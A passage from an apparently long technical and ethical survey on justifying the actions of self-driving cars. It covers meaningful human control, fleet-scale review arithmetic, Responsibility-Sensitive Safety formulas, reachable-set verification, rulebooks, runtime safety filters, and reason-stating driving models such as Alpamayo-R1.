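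*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies the idea to machines. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would kill people and nobody would be responsible. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which they depend. The test is counterfactual, and follows Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a car that has stopped for a pedestrian, it would go roughly like this:

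- If the pedestrian were not there, and there were no other reason to stop, the car would not stop.
- If a pedestrian were there in different circumstances, such as at night or away from a crossing, the car would still stop.

Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Similarly, the network in de Haan and colleagues' example learned to brake when a dashboard light was on.

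The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail in an army. It could also fail in a taxi company if nobody both knew about a problem and accepted responsibility for it. For example, the engineers might know that the software misses some road-closure signs but think that choosing the roads is somebody else's job, while the operations manager accepts responsibility for where the cars go but has never heard of the problem.

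The conditions leave some questions open, including how responsive a system has to be and whose reasons it should track. For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should always comply with traffic rules and sometimes with unwritten conventions. If people and software take turns at driving, as in the cars that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, the system could also track the person's own reasons. Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good, since a car that reliably carried out its owner's wish to intimidate cyclists could meet them.

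Tracking is also a property of a system, so it can't replace the justification of a particular action. A responsive system can still misjudge a gap, and an unresponsive one can slow down in the right place by luck. But when a system has acted well for the reasons in its justification, tracking gives us grounds to expect that it will act well when the same reasons apply again.

### Overtaking a cyclist

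Judging whether a vehicle tracks human reasons requires knowing what those reasons are. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the US or the UK, and their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The researchers asked what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into thirteen categories.

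| Category of reason | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Follow traffic law |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and avoid seeming to threaten people |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to reduce emissions |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians and occupants the same consideration |
| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Avoid needless stops |
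| User and public acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find acceptable |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Follow local customs about who yields |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Leave extra room when something blocks the view |
| Human interaction management | Make the vehicle's intentions clear to others |
| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Monitor the surroundings throughout the trip |
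| Control transition | Warn a human driver in good time before handing over |
| Driver and system vigilance | Don't rely on a human staying alert |

Five of the categories (environmental responsibility, user and public acceptance, and the last three in the table) are each supported by only one expert, so the list is better evidence of which reasons exist than of how much weight they deserve.

The experts then watched a video of an ordinary conflict between such reasons. A car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car is not allowed to cross the double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting to get to.

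The researchers asked experts what would happen next and why. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Some experts also said, unprompted, what the car should do, and only one of these, the specialist in law, said it should stay behind. Several said it should cross the lines and overtake, because following the cyclist closely would cause stress, hold up traffic and frustrate passengers. Experts cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason not to disrupt traffic. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) later used the same situation to test whether language models' decisions respond to such reasons.

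Suryana and colleagues conclude from interviews with eighteen specialists that safety comes first and that the law can give way when strict obedience would undermine important values. The interviews can't settle whether this is right, especially since the researchers asked for predictions and interviewed no regulators.

The case shows why a justification needs a stated standard. Overtaking is unjustified under traffic law, but may well be justified under the ranking that emerged from the interviews. A human driver can decide this each time they are behind a cyclist, whereas a company that programs one answer decides it for its whole fleet.

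### An argument for justifying every action

If a system as a whole drives safely, it isn't obvious why anyone should be able to demand a justification for one of its actions. An argument that they should has three premises:

1. A self-driving vehicle imposes risks on other people.
2. Whoever imposes risks on others owes them reasons.
3. The reasons must concern the particular act.

If all of these are true, the company behind the vehicle must be able to justify each action to the people it puts at risk.

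A critic can argue that a self-driving vehicle removes more risk than it imposes if it crashes less often than the driver it replaces. On this view, total harm matters most, and preventing crashes is a better use of effort than justifying individual actions.

The critic is right about the total, but the total doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose that a city has 100 serious road injuries a year with human drivers and 40 with automated ones, and that 10 of the 40 are injuries to road workers hit by cars that drove through cones, something human drivers there almost never did. The city's roads are much safer overall, but road workers face a new danger. If the company could have fixed the fault, it can't justify that fault to the workers by pointing to the injuries that other people avoided. Counting harm also reveals problems slowly. Waymo's recall report mentions no collisions in the construction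 zones, so a count of injuries from those events would have shown nothing wrong.

Still, the demand for reasons should be limited where it would increase total harm. If a rule requiring justification kept a much safer system off the road for years, people would die because of it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues for explainability on grounds of both outcomes and fair procedure. From the procedural arguments, it concludes that we should avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. Applied directly to driving, this conclusion would rule out driverless cars however safe they were, which seems too strong for decisions a vehicle makes many times a second.

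Human drivers can't reliably give faithful reasons for their actions either. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* argues that many human decisions are as opaque as an AI's, and that people make up many of their explanations afterwards. A driver who sincerely says she braked for a cyclist may have braked at a shadow. Since we let people drive despite this, it seems unfair to expect more faithful explanations from software.

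But we mostly expect a driver to justify her actions. A court can use skid marks, sightlines and witnesses to decide whether she drove carefully enough, without establishing what went on in her brain. A company can similarly use sensor records to justify a vehicle's actions, even if its model is opaque. The objection is therefore an argument against a duty to give faithful explanations, but not against a duty to justify.

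We also have reason to expect somewhat more of software than of human drivers. If a driver stops for a child in sunshine, we can usually assume that she would also stop in the rain, but we can't assume this about a learned policy. A driver's bad habit affects one car at a time, whereas Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Sometimes there is also nobody to question, as in the "Molly problem" that Omeiza (2022) recounts in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, where an empty car hits a girl and nobody sees it.

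It is less clear that the law recognises a duty to justify. Tajouri and colleagues find that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions but does not explicitly require anyone to justify them. The EU's AI Act refers to accountability but does not use the word "justification" either. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, considers explainable AI insufficient for this reason and calls for "justifiable AI", whose decisions people can show to be consistent with society's rules and norms. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that justifications affect whether people accept or contest a decision. A justification could therefore affect whether someone injured by a self-driving car brings a claim.

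Perhaps the company owes people reasons only for the system as a whole, such as its test results and crash rate. Asking for reasons for each act might even do harm, because it could reward systems that explain themselves well over systems that are safe. If one system caused an injury every million miles and explained everything it did fluently, while another caused an injury every two million miles and explained nothing, an authority that graded explanations would approve the more dangerous system. Fluent explanations are also easy to produce, since Kim and colleagues' rationalising network needs only the video and the car's movements.

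An authority can check a self-driving car's action by asking the company for evidence instead of asking the car for an explanation. Whether a plan left enough room to stop depends on positions, speeds and sightlines, not on how well the car describes it. Test results and crash rates are useful to a city deciding whether to admit the cars. But they do little to justify one car's action to a road worker it nearly hit, because the system's average would be practically the same whether or not that car should have been there.

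This reply only partly answers the objection. Requiring evidence that others can check favours systems whose actions are easy to check, and these may not be the safest. For example, accelerating through a closing gap might save a life but seem indefensible under a simple test. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the company should be able to justify any action that puts someone at significant risk, using evidence that others can examine. The car doesn't have to produce a reason for everything it does.

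### What "each action" can mean for a fleet

The company can't know beforehand which actions will need a justification, so it needs some check on all of them. Simple arithmetic shows that people can't do this. Take the 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's recall, and assume that each one drives for ten hours (36,000 seconds) a day and replans ten times a second, as Autoware does by default. The fleet then makes

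3,871 × 36,000 × 10 = 1,393,560,000

plans a day, or about 1.39 billion. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 484,000 people working eight-hour shifts, or 125 per car.

Reviewing manoeuvres instead of plans reduces the work, but not enough. Kim and colleagues' annotators marked more than 26,000 activities, such as speeding up or turning, in about 77 hours of driving, or roughly one every 11 seconds. At that rate, the fleet carries out about 13 million manoeuvres a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would still take about 27,000 reviewers.

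Passengers wouldn't want an account of every action either. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car that explains its actions when it departs from a passenger's request, for example by slowing for a traffic light after the passenger asks it to hurry. Such explanations were useful, but those about small speed changes added little.

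In practice, justifying "each action" has to mean checking every plan automatically and having people review some of them. The automatic check is feasible because Autoware and Waymo already have on-board software that checks trajectories. The number of reviewers depends on how often the check raises an alarm. If one plan in a million raises an alarm, there are about 1,400 alarms a day, which would take 29 people to review at ten minutes each. If one in 10,000 does, the company needs about 2,900 people. The real workload would be lighter, because one bad manoeuvre can set off dozens of alarms in a row.

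Unjustified plans that the check misses are a harder problem. Suppose that one plan in 100 million is unjustified, or about 14 a day, and that the check catches nine out of ten. Reviewers would find about 13 unjustified plans among 1,400 alarms a day, and the check would miss one or two more. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 unflagged plans a day would turn up one of the missed plans about every 2,700 years. Reviewers would do better to look where mistakes are likely, such as at roadworks, or where somebody has complained.

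The catch rate of nine in ten is an assumption, and a company would have to measure the rate for its own check. It could, for example, run the check on plans that experts have already judged to be bad and count how many it flags. The result would be reliable only for the kinds of bad plan that the experts included.

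## Checking each action against explicit safety rules

To check every plan automatically, a company can write rules about distances, speeds and priorities, and reject any plan that breaks them. Some of these rules come with a mathematical proof that a car following them won't cause a crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced the best-known rules of this kind. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law doesn't specify how many metres a driver must leave to meet that duty, and RSS gives a way to calculate the distance.

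No car can avoid every crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides can't stop them from driving into it. The aim of RSS is therefore narrower: the car should never cause a crash. The model formalises five rules of common sense:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

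For the first rule, suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too, though perhaps less hard. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which it still stops in time:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)),

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car,
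- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time,
- b_min is the braking that the rear car can be sure of achieving,
- b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.125 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

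Suppose the real gap is 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | Verdict on a 30-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | Too close |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | Safe |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 m/s², as on snow | 95.5 m | Too close |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | Too close |
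| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | Too close |
| Front car may stop dead | 65.4 m | Too close |

The cars, their speeds and the gap are the same in every row. A modest change in the braking that the rear car can rely on turns a violation into a margin of 8 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time it may not accelerate by more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off while the danger remains. RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became too short last. For instance, a car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop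 drifting. If a crash follows, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for it.

### How a check on the present covers the future

The proof that a car which always responds properly never hits the one in front works by induction, with each stretch of driving handing a safe situation on to the next:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap is safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become dangerous before it can reach zero.
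3. At the moment it becomes dangerous, it equals the safe distance. The formula makes that distance long enough for a proper response to prevent a crash, even in the worst case assumed.
4. The response ends with a safe gap or a stopped car, and the argument starts again from there.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of this proof for cars driving one behind the other, checked by computer with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

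This avoids some of the difficulty of auditing a long plan. A reviewer can check whether the car was following safely using only the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the agreed parameters, without knowing what the car planned to do five seconds later or the probability it assigned to each outcome. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules this way to exclude "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to a crash that is the car's fault. The check also takes little computation on a road where all lanes run in parallel. The car calculates the highest acceleration that each neighbour allows and stays within the lowest of these limits, so ten neighbours require ten calculations instead of one for every combination of their movements.

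The proof of the original formula assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when this isn't true. Suppose the front vehicle is a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car needs much less road to stop than the lorry does. But the car gains 0.75 metres on the lorry before it starts to brake, and another 1.1 metres before its speed falls to the lorry's. If the gap is less than about 1.9 metres, the car hits the lorry while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to include this case.

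RSS also allows a car without priority to pull out at a junction as long as the driver with priority can stop in time, because otherwise the car might never get across in dense traffic. A policy that had learned to edge out and make oncoming drivers brake could therefore pass an RSS check at every step.

### Reachable sets and fallback plans

A stricter check asks what happens if the oncoming driver doesn't brake. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim to guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no crash whatever the others do within the law. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out how the check works in each planning cycle:

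1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker computes every place that each of them could lawfully and physically occupy at each future moment. This is a reachable set.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still get to safety.
4. From that point it plans a fallback that avoids all the reachable sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
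5. If this succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the proposal. If it fails, the car follows the fallback from the previous cycle, which is still valid.

The checker approves only the part of a plan that leaves the vehicle able to avoid a collision, because testing the whole plan would rule out almost every proposal. Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 10 m/s and could either brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 1 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 6 and 10.5 metres, but after three seconds the range is 6.25 to 34.5 metres. Over a long horizon, the reachable sets fill much of the road, and almost any plan intersects one.

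This check deals with two of the problems that make long plans hard to audit. The set contains every lawful sequence, so nobody has to examine billions of possible sequences one at a time. In a manoeuvre such as the left turn across traffic, the checker also identifies the point of no return before the car reaches it, whereas a crash investigator has to search for it afterwards. The policy that makes other drivers brake for the car would fail this check, because an oncoming driver may lawfully keep going.

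*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the same scheme to roads the car can only partly see. The car likewise keeps its previous fallback whenever it can't verify a new one.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving tests with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one test, they placed a foam car in the lane and used a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and swung from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle. Then the fallback took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

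Those tests show that the fallback works when the car needs it, but not how often it would intervene unnecessarily. To measure that, Pek and Althoff recorded people driving a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic and ran the check on the recordings. Of four drives, they reported the one with the most interventions. The check failed to verify the driver's motion in 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%. Their percentages imply that 47 of these interventions were justified, 26 of them because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of these, the software didn't yet know who had the right of way, and in 14 the solver failed to find a fallback. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

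False alarms made up 0.87% of the checks. That rate would be tolerable to a passenger, but a fleet making 1.39 billion plans a day would produce 12 million false alarms. That is far too many for people to review, so the system has to act on the results of a check like this without human review.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic law contains much more than safe distances, and a computer can check a law only if somebody has written it precisely. Many researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "at every moment" and F≤3 for "at some moment within the next three seconds", two simplified rules might read:

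- G(red light → not crossing the stop line)
- G(another car cuts in → F≤3(safe distance))

The second rule must be checked over the whole sequence of events, because it allows the car three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. A check of only the instant just after the cut-in would find a violation, because the gap is then too short.

*SanDRA* (2025) combines such formulas with reachable sets to check a language model's driving decisions. For each proposed action, the software computes which states the car could reach while carrying out the action and obeying the formalised rules. It works through the proposals in order until it verifies one as safe, and computes a fallback in parallel.

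A formula of this kind is either true or false, which is a problem when every available path breaks some rule. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the line beside it is solid, a car that never crosses a solid line will wait until someone tows the van.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way around this that they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more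 than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

One of their examples fits the van, if we take the lane boundary to be the solid line. The car has four paths:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the van | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |
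| d: cross the line and pass on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Suppose that avoiding a blockage ranks highest, a short path ranks lowest, and staying inside the line and keeping clearance fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Then a is the worst choice, and c beats d because it is shorter, but b and c aren't ranked against each other. The car squeezes past the van (b) if staying inside the line ranks above clearance, and crosses the line (c) if clearance ranks higher. The specialists who disagreed about overtaking a cyclist across double yellow lines were arguing about this kind of ranking.

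Crossing the line is easier to justify because the reason is written down before the car does it, and anyone can dispute it. Censi and colleagues think the priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines what it would take to let automated vehicles break traffic rules for safety, using speeding and mounting the pavement as its cases.

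Strict ranking can also produce odd results. Any gain on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one, so a car that ranks clearance first would cross a solid line if it were one centimetre short of the required clearance. Engineers can reduce this problem by counting tiny violations as zero. The choice is harder when the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues capture the idea behind RSS by ranking the avoidance of crashes that are the car's fault above the avoidance of crashes that others cause, so the car hits the object. It would do so even if hitting the object were deadlier, unless a rule about harm ranked higher still.

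### A safety filter around an end-to-end model

Engineers can keep the learned model and run these checks as a runtime safety filter between it and the vehicle's controls. The idea goes back to the simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified simple one that takes over when safety is at risk (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Only the simple controller and the switch between the two need a proof. In the RSS version described in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the complex controller drives while the safe distance holds, and the simple one carries out the proper response when it doesn't.

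In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a safety guard to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model, without changing the model itself. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If the model's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all the limits, and an engineer can trace the change to the rule that caused it.

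The test used 100 short simulated routes with unfamiliar versions of rare hazards, each driven three times.

| Result on unfamiliar hazards | Model alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

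With 300 runs, the pedestrian figures correspond to about 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it. The difference is encouraging, but some of it could be chance, because the sample is not large and the results for the model alone come from a public leaderboard instead of a fresh run. On familiar versions of the same hazards, the guard lowered the share of clean routes from 93.3% to 92.3%.

The guard can block a command but can't plan a better route. In one test, after the model steered into the oncoming lane, the guard permitted only stopping, so the car stayed there until time ran out.

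This is an improvement in test results rather than a guarantee. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public work on end-to-end driving still offers better benchmark scores instead of formal proofs.

### Errors in what the car perceives

In *Implementing the RSS Model*, Mobileye claims that a car which applies RSS to any driving policy "will never cause an accident". However, the proof relies on the distances estimated by the car's computer, which can be wrong. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the computer also has no reachable set for that person to check the car's actions against.

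The planner and the checker may also make the same mistake. John McDermid of the University of York raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, which collects comments on the 2020 paper by Pek and colleagues. If they share sensors, which he thinks likely because of the cost, the checker will approve a bad plan for the same reason the planner proposed it. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues is partly exposed to this problem because it gets its detected objects from the network it checks. But it also uses raw radar returns, which let it brake for a painted wall that the model had treated as open road.

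Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if one error in a hundred has a shared cause, such as heavy spray, they will fail together about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how independent the errors are, which is difficult to demonstrate.

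The check also requires an accurate estimate of how hard the car can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that worn tyres, hot brakes, slopes and patches of ice can all reduce braking below the assumed value. In the earlier example, a gap of 45 metres passes the check, which assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s². If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs a gap of 95.5 metres.

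Another commenter, Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex, objected that the method of Pek and colleagues doesn't seem to account for how certain the car is about what it perceives. Newer filters address this, including one in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) that becomes more or less cautious depending on confidence and keeps its safety certificate however its caution varies. The certificate still does not hold if the assumptions about the operational design domain fail, so it does not protect a car that is confident but wrong about the ice.

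### Assumptions about other people

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common sense, since they may not. Their own method has a similar weakness because it assumes that others obey the law. They write that if a crash happens anyway, the car's maker can show that somebody else broke the rules. Chrisley called this "cold comfort" for victims' families if the car could have predicted the illegal behaviour and avoided the crash.

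Pek and Althoff say that their prediction adjusts when a particular road user misbehaves. RSS covers such cases with its fifth rule. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must swerve into the next lane, even across lane markings, if that won't cause a different collision. This rule makes RSS more humane than its critics suggest, but it only requires the car to try to avoid a crash. RSS still guarantees no crashes only if everyone responds properly.

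### Excessive caution

A checker can always keep a car safe by blocking all movement. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres for two cars at 25 m/s, depending on the assumptions about braking. The longest applies to a car on ice behind one that can brake extremely hard. A car that always kept that distance would be useless on a dry summer day. They also point out that traffic would stop altogether if cars assumed that a child was waiting behind every parked car to run out at the worst moment.

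Benjamin Heydecker of University College London noted that the checker in the 2020 paper steers around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they step into the road, and expected low speeds and stop-go driving. McDermid pointed to an example in which the car would follow its fallback more than half the time. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) responds that tests on recorded traffic show no excessive caution. The 1.64% intervention rate supports this for one route on which the driver mostly had priority, but it is little evidence of how the checker would perform in a crowded city centre.

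Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or a hill with possible ice, and proving safety separately in each. The car can then follow closely on dry tarmac and drop back as it approaches a freezing bridge. The car may still misidentify its region, which would invalidate the proof, but testing whether it identifies regions correctly is easier than testing a single worst case for all roads.

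Stopping isn't always safe either. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University observed in the same collection of comments that a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and the Cruise taxi that braked halfway through its turn was hit where it stopped. Pek and Althoff therefore require the fallback to end somewhere suitable, which works only if the map marks such places correctly.

### Who decides what is reasonable

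RSS replaces the word "reasonable" with numbers that somebody has to choose. One of them is b_max, the hardest braking a car should expect from the car in front. With a very high b_max, the proof covers nearly every real driver, but the car leaves gaps that disrupt traffic. Lowering it helps traffic flow but means the proof covers fewer cases. Choosing the value means deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving, which can't be settled by physics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

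Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree, and say that regulators should set the parameters. So far, the industry has made more progress on choosing which assumptions to state than on setting their values. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model must consider in a set of scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports an amendment in May that adds more scenarios and road users. The working group's voting members include Waymo, Aurora, Nvidia and Zoox. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers guidance on finding suitable values. IEEE's page on the working group states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

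A maker that assumes braking of 6 m/s² and a regulator that assumes 4 will therefore disagree about whether a car 30 metres behind another is at a safe distance, and both can produce a valid proof. The best reply from defenders of explicit rules is that the maker and the regulator at least know what they disagree about. They can challenge the assumed braking value, b_min, before the car leaves the factory, whereas a court decides what was "reasonable" only after somebody is hurt.

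## Reasons stated by the driving model itself

An explicit safety rule gives reviewers a reason written before the car moved. Learned planners have no such rules, but some recent ones generate a one-sentence reason for each decision, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", before outputting a path. If that sentence gave the real cause of the path, reviewers would know which facts to check. Researchers have begun to test whether it does, and the results vary widely between models.

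### From captions to written reasoning

BDD-X is a public dataset of annotated driving videos that Kim and colleagues collected in 2018. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) places it on the lowest level of a well-known hierarchy of causal questions. The dataset covers which things occur together, such as braking and red lights, but not what the car would have done if the light had been green.

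Their system generated its sentence after a separate network had chosen the action. Engineers can also draw that network's region weights over the image as an attention map. Such maps are attractive as explanations because they come from the network's own calculation, but they only narrow down which regions may have affected the output. A region can have a high weight and still make little difference, so engineers have to hide it and run the network again to measure its effect.

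Later models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take in camera images and write text before producing a driving path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) describes two early designs. EMMA writes a four-part rationale before its path. ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision, then compresses the result into a single signal for its planner.

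Writing the reason first lets it influence the plan but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text. In OmniDrive, for example, the planner never receives the written reasoning, so the text can only be a rationalisation.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

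NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is the best documented of these models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier datasets for vague reasons, such as advice to be cautious, and for hindsight. Annotators who had watched a whole clip sometimes cited causes that appeared only after the driver had made the decision. NVIDIA's replacement is a "chain of causation", a short text that links one driving decision to the things that prompted it. A human annotator produces it like this:

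1. Software selects a clip containing a clear decision and marks a keyframe, usually about half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
2. The annotator watches the two seconds before the keyframe and notes anything that might matter, such as a stopped lorry or a narrow lane.
3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's first decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry about speed (seven options, such as yielding) and one about position (eight options, such as changing lane).
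4. The annotator writes the reason, using only factors noted in step 2, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.

Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, for example, the reason is the car in front. A second annotator checks every label, and auditors check 10% to 20% of them again. People labelled only about a tenth of the dataset's 700,000 video segments, and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way.

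The procedure removes hindsight about the causes of a decision, but the annotator has still seen what the driver did. Suryana and colleagues object that such labels describe observed behaviour after the fact, so training a model on them is not evidence that its reasoning influences its decisions.

Training has three stages. The language model first learns to output paths, coded as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. Then it learns to imitate the labelled reasons together with the recorded paths. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for three things:

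- A larger reasoning model compares its text with the reference label and gives a grade from 0 to 5.
- Software translates the path into simple movements, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- The path earns more if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and isn't jerky.

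The second reward links the reasoning to the plan, but only loosely. It checks the described behaviour ("slow down") but not the cause ("for the pedestrian"), so a model that slows for a traffic light and writes that it is slowing for a cyclist would get the full reward. The reward also can't distinguish reasoning that determines the path from reasoning that merely predicts it.

While the car is driving, a separate decoder generates the path from the language model's internal state, which represents the images, the car's recent motion and the text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the decoder can also produce a sensible path from the images alone.

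### What the reasoning adds

*Alpamayo-R1* compares the model with a version that NVIDIA trained on the same clips without the reasons. The first row below gives the average distance from the human driver's path over six seconds, using the best of six attempts. The other rows come from 75 difficult simulated scenarios, where an "event" is a close encounter or leaving the road.

| Measure | Paths only | Paths and reasons |
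|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometres between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
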